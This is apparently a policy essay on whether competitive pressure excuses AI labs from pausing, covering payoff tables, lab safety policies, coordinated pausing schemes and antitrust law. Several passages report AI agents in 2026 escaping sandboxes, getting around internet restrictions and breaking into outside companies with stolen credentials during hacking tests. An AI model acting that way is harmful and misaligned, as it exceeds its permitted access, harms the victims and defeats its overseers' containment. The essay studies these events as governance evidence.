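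Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, focused on that third danger in her 2023 Time article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She compared AI developers to people standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. They could all reach it by walking carefully, but one of them considers sprinting because he thinks he would do it more carefully than the next person, who might sprint at any moment. If the ice breaks, everybody drowns. The sprinter's reasoning is the lesser-evil version of the excuse, and it is persuasive only if somebody else really is about to run.

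Her point changes which game the countries are playing. Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, both countries holding back at 70, losing the race at 20 and losing control of AI at 0. If both race, each wins half the time. The table shows the country's expected payoff at two levels of risk, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do.

| | 10% risk of losing control | 40% risk of losing control |
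|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| We race, they hold back | 90 | 60 |
| They race, we hold back | 18 | 12 |
| Both race | 54 | 36 |

At a risk of 10%, the country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40%, racing against a rival that holds back has a payoff of only 60, less than the 70 the country gets if both hold back, so the game becomes an assurance game. With these values, the switch happens at a risk of 30%.

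But at a 40% risk, a country that holds back alone still does badly, scoring 12 against 36 if it races too. A government that greatly fears losing control would therefore still race if it were sure that its rival was racing. Holding back alone becomes the best choice only if losing the race is not so terrible and a second racer adds a lot of danger. For example, if losing were worth 50 instead of 20, the second racer would have to raise the risk from 40% to more than 60%.

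The thin-ice argument therefore does not refute the excuse, but a government that greatly fears losing control can use it only if it has good evidence that its rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, though they may have misjudged Beijing, whose plans are hard to read from outside. The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts it at 10% and Beijing at 40%, Washington will race in any case, and Beijing will race because Washington does.

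## AI: what labs promised, and what happened when some held back

Two governments in a race can each cite the other as a reason to continue, and AI companies have written similar reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's first policy on competition, by contrast, promised that the company would stop competing if a suitable rival was winning.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made that promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter warned that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. *Mission culture values*, a web page that reprints part of the Charter, gives the typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next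 two years".

Under this clause, a competitor's progress was a reason to stop. But only OpenAI could decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and directors seldom conclude that a rival shares their values when it is about to beat them. According to the Charter, OpenAI also had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence the technology's effect on society, so it always had a reason to think it was too early to step aside.

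OpenAI later suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. In *Our principles*, it expects periods when it will have to solve safety problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI does not promise to help a rival win in either passage.

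In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs, to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment, and it would still keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. This is a cautious form of the no-difference version of the excuse, and it works only if the rival's model has already done most of the damage. A second unsafe model reaches new users and gives attackers another system to try, so it usually adds some harm.

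Anthropic began with a lesser-evil argument. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 to put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they thought leading on safety meant building advanced models, because theory and policy papers would not be enough. The chief executive, Amodei (2026), restates the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a careful company can make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without that company. Such a company publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and it attracts talented people whom rivals then try to win with similar practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

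Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". It is a better argument than claiming to be more careful than a rival, because if Anthropic's example makes other labs safer, the danger falls no matter who builds the most powerful system. But Amodei concedes that the example works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low to make that worthwhile.

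Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to limit how far the company would go along with the race. The first version, of September 2023, promised to hold back any model that was too risky until the company had adequate safeguards, and to define the fourth level of danger before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model without publicly defining the fourth level in the way it had promised. The company replied that it had changed that rule in October 2024.

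Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much more. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a lead is hard to hold, since the median leader on Epoch AI's index has kept first place for only about seven weeks. Together with OpenAI's clause, this means that if a third lab released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its requirements and Anthropic, without a significant lead, could continue development.

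In June Anthropic said a real pause would need the agreement of every frontier lab and the support of governments, and it doubted that even this would stop cheating. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes the company's explanation that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that some rival will always refuse.

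### Accidents at four labs

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Other labs soon reported break-ins too, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, and on 5 August Meta reported a similar break-in by its Muse model. On 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies in May.

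These incidents differed greatly in scale, but they weaken the lesser-evil version of the excuse for all four companies. A lab that justifies taking part in the race by pointing to less careful rivals needs a better record than theirs, and after that summer none of the four could easily claim one.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reports 1,324 signatures. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter and reprinted it in his newsletter, notes that chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The signatories warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research and were under intense competitive pressure. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately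 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Some of the signatories had the authority to slow down their own companies. By asking the government for help instead, they were in effect claiming that they had no choice but to continue. We can't tell from their request whether they thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a lab would want a rule that binds everyone in either one if it doubted that its rivals would hold back.

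Both leading labs slowed parts of their work that August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for running models the company does not yet trust. The pause on training for release lasted about two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

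### Amodei's first essay and the replies

By early September, people inside the labs were openly asking for someone to slow them all down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called "racing forward at all costs" absurd given the stakes. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

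The next day, 12 September, Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

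Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense when campaigners first called for one in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Newer models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on that work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a delay of the same length would be more useful now than in 2023.

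His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

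Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, which slow a lab very little. Amodei left slowing down to joint action, partly because some forms of it raise legal problems.

Other lab leaders replied within days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman's promise is the best evidence so far for Amodei's Race to the Top, since the leading rival matched a safety practice on the day Anthropic announced it. But the practice required little sacrifice. Mowshowitz reports that neither lab has since given evaluators all the access that "employee-like" suggests, because the labs have trade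 secrets to protect and full access is a nuisance.

Donald Trump was much less receptive. Axios reported that he rejected guardrails for AI, saying that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president, and later in the month he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His summit with Xi Jinping did contribute something to Amodei's third step. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue about superintelligence, though Beijing's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. A Global Times commentary dismissed the American dispute over slowing down as no real conflict. The incident channel could help each of two suspicious governments learn what the other is doing, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI.

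On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord has no legal force, and none of these terms limits the speed of development. Every American frontier lab signed it, perhaps because its terms were so light that none had to worry about losing ground to the others.

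OpenAI was already holding back by then, though mainly because it had lost control of its agents again. On 20 September an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, and the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools until it had better safeguards. Eight days later, news broke that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

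### A delayed model and a waiting period

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei published his second essay. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft and to make the model's behaviour more reliable. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

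The median leader keeps first place for a little over six weeks. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 3 points every six weeks in 2026, and Claude Fable 5 led by 1 point when it took first place in June. So Amodei is right that a six-week delay could make a lab lose its place at the front.

Anthropic says it used the time to work on safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei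 acknowledges they will make up some of the lost time.

The essay's more original idea is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

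A fixed wait limits how quickly a lab can use each AI model to help build the next. Suppose the lab needs a certain number of days to build each new model and cannot start until the wait is over. The table shows how many generations of models it could build in a year.

| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
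| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

A two-week wait hardly matters at today's pace, but it would matter more if AI cut the time to build a model to a few weeks. A 90-day wait would limit a lab to about four model generations a year, however fast its research became. The table overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the older model while they wait. The rule also depends on distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, and Tech Trenches points out that the company draws this line itself.

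Amodei will impose 14 days on his own company, Anthropic, and wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The difference of about seven to eleven weeks is only a rough measure of how much caution he thinks competition prevents, because he calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen them. Still, few people who say that rivals force them to hurry have given a figure for how much.

He has not given up the competitor argument either. He still thinks stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended this position with numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.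 But if Anthropic has only a 20% chance of building the system that matters, taking part raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 64%, and 4 percentage points of added risk from racing would cancel that gain.

OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. That statement is closer to the spirit of the Charter than the Preparedness Framework's clause on competitors is. But they did not propose a first limit or explain who would check on the labs and punish any that broke the rules.

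NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This is the difficulty in an assurance game. OpenAI's first contribution was to publish its models' scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI treats as a rough IQ test for models. Rivals can learn from those scores how capable OpenAI's models are, but a nervous rival needs to know how careful OpenAI is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning how close the competition is can even make teams more reckless. Reports from embedded evaluators would be more useful.

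### What rivals did meanwhile

The table lists the main pauses from August to November 2026.

| Start | Company | What it held back | For how long | Followed an incident of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for release | About two weeks | Yes |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training exercises and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | Yes |
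| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | It failed internal safety tests |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | No |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No |

None of these pauses stopped the other labs from releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop and ten days after Amodei's call for a slower pace. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

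The pauses therefore support the factual half of the no-difference version of the excuse. When one lab held back, its rivals went on releasing models, and customers did not have to wait. But companies plan model launches months ahead, so Google and Anthropic would probably have released these models anyway, like the second gunman in Parfit's example, who was going to fire whatever the first one did. Britain's sale of fighters to Saudi Arabia was different, because it replaced a sale that Congress had blocked. There is no sign that a rival sped up to exploit a pause, although outsiders would probably not have seen it.

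The timing also suggests a more hopeful reading. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic could delay for six weeks because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems, and Chinese labs had fallen further behind as copying American models became harder. If so, Anthropic held back when it had reason to think its rivals were not about to overtake it, as a lab in an assurance game would. A lab that cared only about its position would also have found this a convenient moment to hold back. But Google was not slowing down, so Anthropic did take some risk.

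### What holding back cost

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not published a figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called Anthropic's postponements "costly delays", also without a figure. Amodei was more specific about an earlier delay, writing in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The one-point margin in June fits that account but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how large the lead would have been without the delay.

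Investors' behaviour gives some independent evidence. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay as a business risk in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Investors could read this before they bought, and Anthropic still raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. It could hardly have done so if investors had thought a delay of a month or more would be fatal.

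The share price after the essay is weaker evidence. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. But a widely followed share index was adding Anthropic that day, so funds that track the index had to buy the stock at the close of trading. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay, and some investors may have liked that Anthropic was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too.

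A chip shortage may also have made restraint cheaper. In September so many people were using GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui. A company turning customers away can serve them with the chips freed by pausing a training run, so in the short term it loses less revenue by pausing than a company with spare capacity would. OpenAI did not say that it used its chips this way, and it may still lose revenue later if its next model arrives after a competitor's.

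On this evidence, a leading lab can hold back for a few weeks without coming close to ruin, so the compulsion version of the excuse fails for pauses of that length. It could still hold for a year-long pause, which no lab has tried. Anthropic's experience would therefore give little reassurance to the directors imagined at the start, whose safety staff wanted a year.

### How much so few pauses can show

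Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic's pause happened as described. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to start. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training them, as it would have anyway. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, an employee who knew that the pause was fake could say so, and evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have begun working inside the company. These safeguards make an outright lie unlikely, but they would not show whether the delay was longer than the company would have needed for other reasons.

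Even a real pause can also slow progress very little. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that speed, a lab that stopped for six weeks would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. Amodei had said in September that progress would still seem fast, and by METR's estimate it would be much faster than before he called for a slowdown.

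The forced pauses are weak evidence of whether a lab will give up an advantage for safety. OpenAI stopped because its agents kept getting out, and any company in that position has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and its own staff. Governments also applied pressure. *AI #173*, a weekly AI news roundup, lists a White House pause on AI deployment among its topics. Only Anthropic's autumn delays look largely voluntary, and the company's lead and coming share sale may have made them easier.

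A lab that held back while a rival was clearly overtaking it would provide more informative evidence. Anthropic could do so in January, because Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if its safety work is not ready. Two labs that agreed in advance to hold back together and let evaluators check would provide a different kind of evidence. Altman raised the idea with his staff in September, and both companies were still asking for common rules at the end of November.

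Amodei thinks voluntary action will not be enough, and wrote that only law can ensure widespread compliance with the rules. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam replied that large companies would help write such rules and use them to shut out smaller ones, and that Amodei says nothing about how to keep regulators honest. He has a point about rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. But a waiting period on frontier models would apply to the few labs already ahead, and would set them back the most.

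## Whether competition gives AI labs a duty to coordinate

A frontier lab that asks for common rules because it cannot afford to slow down alone has named what stands in its way. By its own account it sees the danger and would hold back if its rivals did, so all it lacks is an agreement. If that is true, the excuse brings an obligation with it, because a lab can help to bring an agreement about. The argument has four steps:

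1. The lab thinks everyone would be safer if the leading labs held back together.
2. Only the lack of an agreement stops it from holding back.
3. It can take steps, at a cost it can bear, that make an agreement more likely.
4. Anyone who offers an obstacle as an excuse must do what they reasonably can to remove it.

The lab must therefore work for the agreement.

A driver whose brakes fail without warning has an excuse for hitting a parked car. If she leaves them unrepaired and hits another car a week later, she has no excuse, even though she couldn't stop that time either. Competition should likewise become a weaker excuse the longer a lab knows about the dangers of a race and does not address them. OpenAI's Charter warned of a race in 2018, so by 2026 the company had known about the danger for eight years.

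The second step is the most likely to be false. A lab may also keep developing AI because it expects to make a fortune, or because, like Amodei, it thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. An agreement among American labs would not remove either reason. A lab with these motives isn't lying when it mentions competition, but competition explains only part of what it does and excuses at most that part.

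### Bribes and the ten just men

In business, people often make the blunter excuse that everyone is doing it. In 1991 the ethicist Ronald Green proposed five conditions under which a manager might be justified in copying a common bad practice. Richard De George's reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), begins with the observation that people don't usually accept this justification. Children try it on their parents without success, and companies try it when they pay bribes in countries where their competitors do. When Abraham pleaded for Sodom, he asked God to spare the city if it held ten just men, and did not suggest that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

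Even if Green is right that the plea sometimes works, it works only under certain conditions, which a company can often help to change. A manager who hates paying bribes can press the government to prosecute everyone who pays them, himself included. If he does nothing like this for ten years, the most likely explanation is that the bribes suit him.

### The herder's first obligation

Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, considers herders who share a pasture that too many animals would ruin. If 100 animals graze there, a herder who adds one gets its whole value and bears about a hundredth of the damage. A herder who removes one loses its whole value and gets back about a hundredth of the improvement, which a neighbour may use up by adding an animal. No single herd harms the pasture, so Johnson concludes that no herder is obliged to reduce a herd alone, because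 the sacrifice would achieve nothing and he thinks morality does not demand fruitless sacrifices.

He admits that most people disagree and believe each of us should use only as much as everyone could safely use. He thinks they confuse acting alone with doing one's share of a joint scheme. Once a scheme exists, breaking it is free riding and plainly wrong. Before then, the herder's first obligation is to work for one, and someone has to start that work.

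Johnson argues that organising is less hopeless than restraint, even though every herder would like the others to do it, because a neighbour can eat the grass a herder saves but can't take over the benefits of her organising. The tragedy of the commons also depends on herders communicating only by adding or removing animals, and real herders can talk. A lab that responds to its rivals only by releasing or withholding models has chosen to put itself in the same position as herders who don't talk.

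It is unclear who has this duty. No lab can bring about a joint slowdown alone, and nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. The labs could do it together, but they have no way of deciding as a group. Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) solves this by giving each member a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once formed, the group has the duty to act. On this view, each lab has a duty to help set up a body that could order a pause, and that body would have the duty to pause.

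In her later book, *Group Duties*, Collins adds the condition that no other group could meet the demand better. A lab might use this to argue that slowing AI is the government's job. That may be true, but the lab should then help the government do it, especially if the government is reluctant. *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, a commentary on the book, criticises her defence of her position, which includes the view that only groups with a way of making decisions can have duties. Rejecting that view would not help the labs, because the industry might then already have a duty to slow down, organised or not.

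Johnson derives the duty to coordinate from everybody's general duty to promote the common good, which nobody can measure. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees that the duty exists but gives it a firmer basis. People who do something risky must take reasonable precautions against hurting others, as the organisers of a firework display must. When the harm would come from many people's combined acts, one of those precautions is to seek a joint solution. Contributors therefore owe more effort than bystanders, and a company that trains frontier models owes more than a university or a newspaper does. Kahn lets her herders go on grazing in the meantime because the pasture feeds and clothes their families, a justification that few people at a frontier lab could give for their jobs.

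### Restraint as well as organising

Johnson's conclusion would suit a lab that wants to race at full speed while it lobbies. But he says his argument does not cover a user who could ruin the commons alone, and a lab whose model might escape control or help somebody make a weapon may be such a user. That lab has an ordinary duty not to cause a disaster, whatever its rivals do. The lab could answer that a rival's model would cause the same disaster, but that is true only if one model would cause a disaster whenever the other would. If each of two models has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%, and either lab could cut it to 10% by stopping.

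Whether a lab should hold back alone also depends on how much it would lose. Johnson compares this to a bet, and a bet with a smaller stake can be worth making at longer odds. Leading labs can hardly claim his exemption from holding back alone when the delay is only a few weeks, since they easily survived such delays in 2026.

Holding back can also help produce the agreement. Marion Hourdequin's *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), a reply to Johnson, argues that cutting one's own emissions communicates something to other people and can make the shared problem easier to solve. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is a small example. Johnson had already accepted that people who urge cuts they haven't made can look like hypocrites, and he later agreed that we owe limited cuts in support of the effort to reach an agreement. He still worries that people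 will treat private sacrifice as a substitute for that effort. A lab that delayed one model and considered its duty done would make that mistake.

The duty to coordinate adds to the duty of restraint. A lab should withhold any model whose own risk is intolerable, hold back further as much as its competitive position allows, and work for an agreement on the restraint it can't manage alone.

### Promises that somebody can check

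Anthropic's claim that a real pause would need every frontier lab is a forecast about other companies. In a conditional commitment, Anthropic would name those companies, specify what it would stop and for how long, and bind itself to begin the pause on the day they did.

Such a promise is safer than holding back unconditionally. In the assurance game described earlier, a lab gets 4 if both labs hold back, 3 if it alone goes on, 2 if both go on and 1 if it alone holds back. Suppose it promises to hold back for as long as its rival does. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps its side, and d the chance that the lab would discover a breach in time and go on as well. The promise is then worth 4p + (1 − p)(1 + d), while simply going on is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). The promise is better whenever:

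p > (1 − d) / (2 − d)

| Chance of discovering a breach in time (d) | Trust needed in the rival (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | above 50% |
| 50% | above 33% |
| 75% | above 20% |
| 90% | above 9% |

A lab that has no way to check on its rival can promise to coordinate only if it believes the rival will probably keep its word, but a lab that would detect nine in ten breaches can make that promise even to a rival it expects to cheat.

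In a prisoner's dilemma, the lab is also tempted to break a mutual promise itself. Cheating secretly gets it 4 instead of 3, but only 2 if its rival finds out and goes on too. If d is the chance that the rival finds out, cheating is worth 4 − 2d on average, so keeping the promise is better when d exceeds one half.

The payoffs are invented, and violations could be hard to discover "in time" when a few weeks decide who leads. But better checking makes an agreement less dependent on trust. A lab that says it can't trust its rivals should therefore be willing to pay for inspection and to be inspected first, since its rivals have the same doubts about it.

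The duty to coordinate also requires candour about risk, because the lab that fears the danger least can keep the whole race going. A lab that believes the risk is high should publish its estimate and evidence, including the embarrassing parts, so that rivals and legislators can judge them. Because voluntary promises can lapse, it should also support binding rules, even ones that would put it at a disadvantage.

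### Four ways to organise a pause

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme of this kind for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It has five steps:

1. Somebody tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models.
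3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety standard, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

During a pause the labs would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. They would therefore have to keep their frontier models closed, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

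A test result triggers the pause, so the labs needn't agree beforehand on how fast AI should advance. A director who thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign, expecting that no model will fail. But the scheme covers only dangers that the tests can reveal, so it would not address Amodei's worry that AI research as a whole is moving too fast.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

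| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells the other labs | Who decides when work resumes | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Labs, outsiders or both | Nobody in particular, since results are public | Each lab | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The lab whose model failed | The labs together | Penalties in a contract |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the labs | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor, which has access to the models |
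| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | Investigations and fines |

They consider voluntary pausing the worst of the four, though the easiest to start. A single lab that doesn't take part can cause severe harm, and a lab that runs its own tests can design them, deliberately or not, so that its models pass. The pauses of 2026 came closest to this version, but rivals largely skipped the third step.

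Under a pausing agreement, labs would commit by contract to pause, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes. They could sign the contract with one another, or each could accept it as a condition of joining the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Courts seldom force a company to do what it promised, so a lab with a very profitable model could pay the penalty and continue, unless the penalty rose with its revenue.

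Alaga and Schuett thought a mutual auditor was the most promising version that labs might realistically accept. One auditor would run the same tests on every lab's models, and the labs would not have to tell each other about failures. But a company might lose billions of dollars because of one auditor's judgement. A leading lab could also exploit the system by exaggerating a danger to stall its competitors. If labs used different auditors, a lab that had fallen behind might welcome a failure that let it catch up.

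They think the law should eventually require the tests and the pauses, because only then would a democratically accountable body take part in the decision. But laws take time, and companies would lobby to weaken them.

Every version of a coordinated pause has to define what counts as failing a test and which other models are "similar" enough to stop. Alaga and Schuett leave both open, and labs could argue for years over either. Progress might also jump when a pause ends, because researchers who may not train large models can keep improving their methods and then apply them all at once. Somebody also has to confirm that the model on sale is the one that was tested. OpenAI's own documentation showed that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested in 2023 differed from the one it released.

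### What competition law allows

A promise among competitors to withhold their best products is, on its face, the kind of agreement that competition law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. If five labs delayed their new models together, each would save money and could charge more for its existing models.

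Good intentions may not protect AI labs that coordinate from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. American courts can weigh an agreement's effects on competition, but since that ruling a company can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. European law is more flexible because Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that promote technical progress, provided they give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place.

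An agreement among competitors to hold back can also make people less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. Labs that quietly agreed to keep their safety tests equally light would be doing something similar.

Alaga and Schuett, who point out that they are not antitrust experts, suggest how labs could lower the legal risk. Each lab could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and an auditor or regulator could pass on the news of a failed test. They advise labs to consult the authorities first, keep commercially sensitive information to themselves, and avoid limits on price or output that would profit them. They also advise against retaliating against labs that stay out, which rules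 out anything like the trade bans in the CFC treaty. Governments can threaten such bans, but private companies probably can't.

Even a public conditional promise can create antitrust risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A promise about safety testing is very different from an offer on prices, but a lab that named its rivals and its terms would be wise to ask the authorities first.

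Antitrust law may bar American labs from agreeing among themselves to a waiting period, but they can jointly ask the government to impose one, because the courts protect joint petitions for new laws, even self-interested ones. Labs have no duty to break the law, so antitrust rules limit what they owe. But a lab that cites those rules as its reason for not coordinating should be able to show that it asked for an exemption.

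### Who should set the pace

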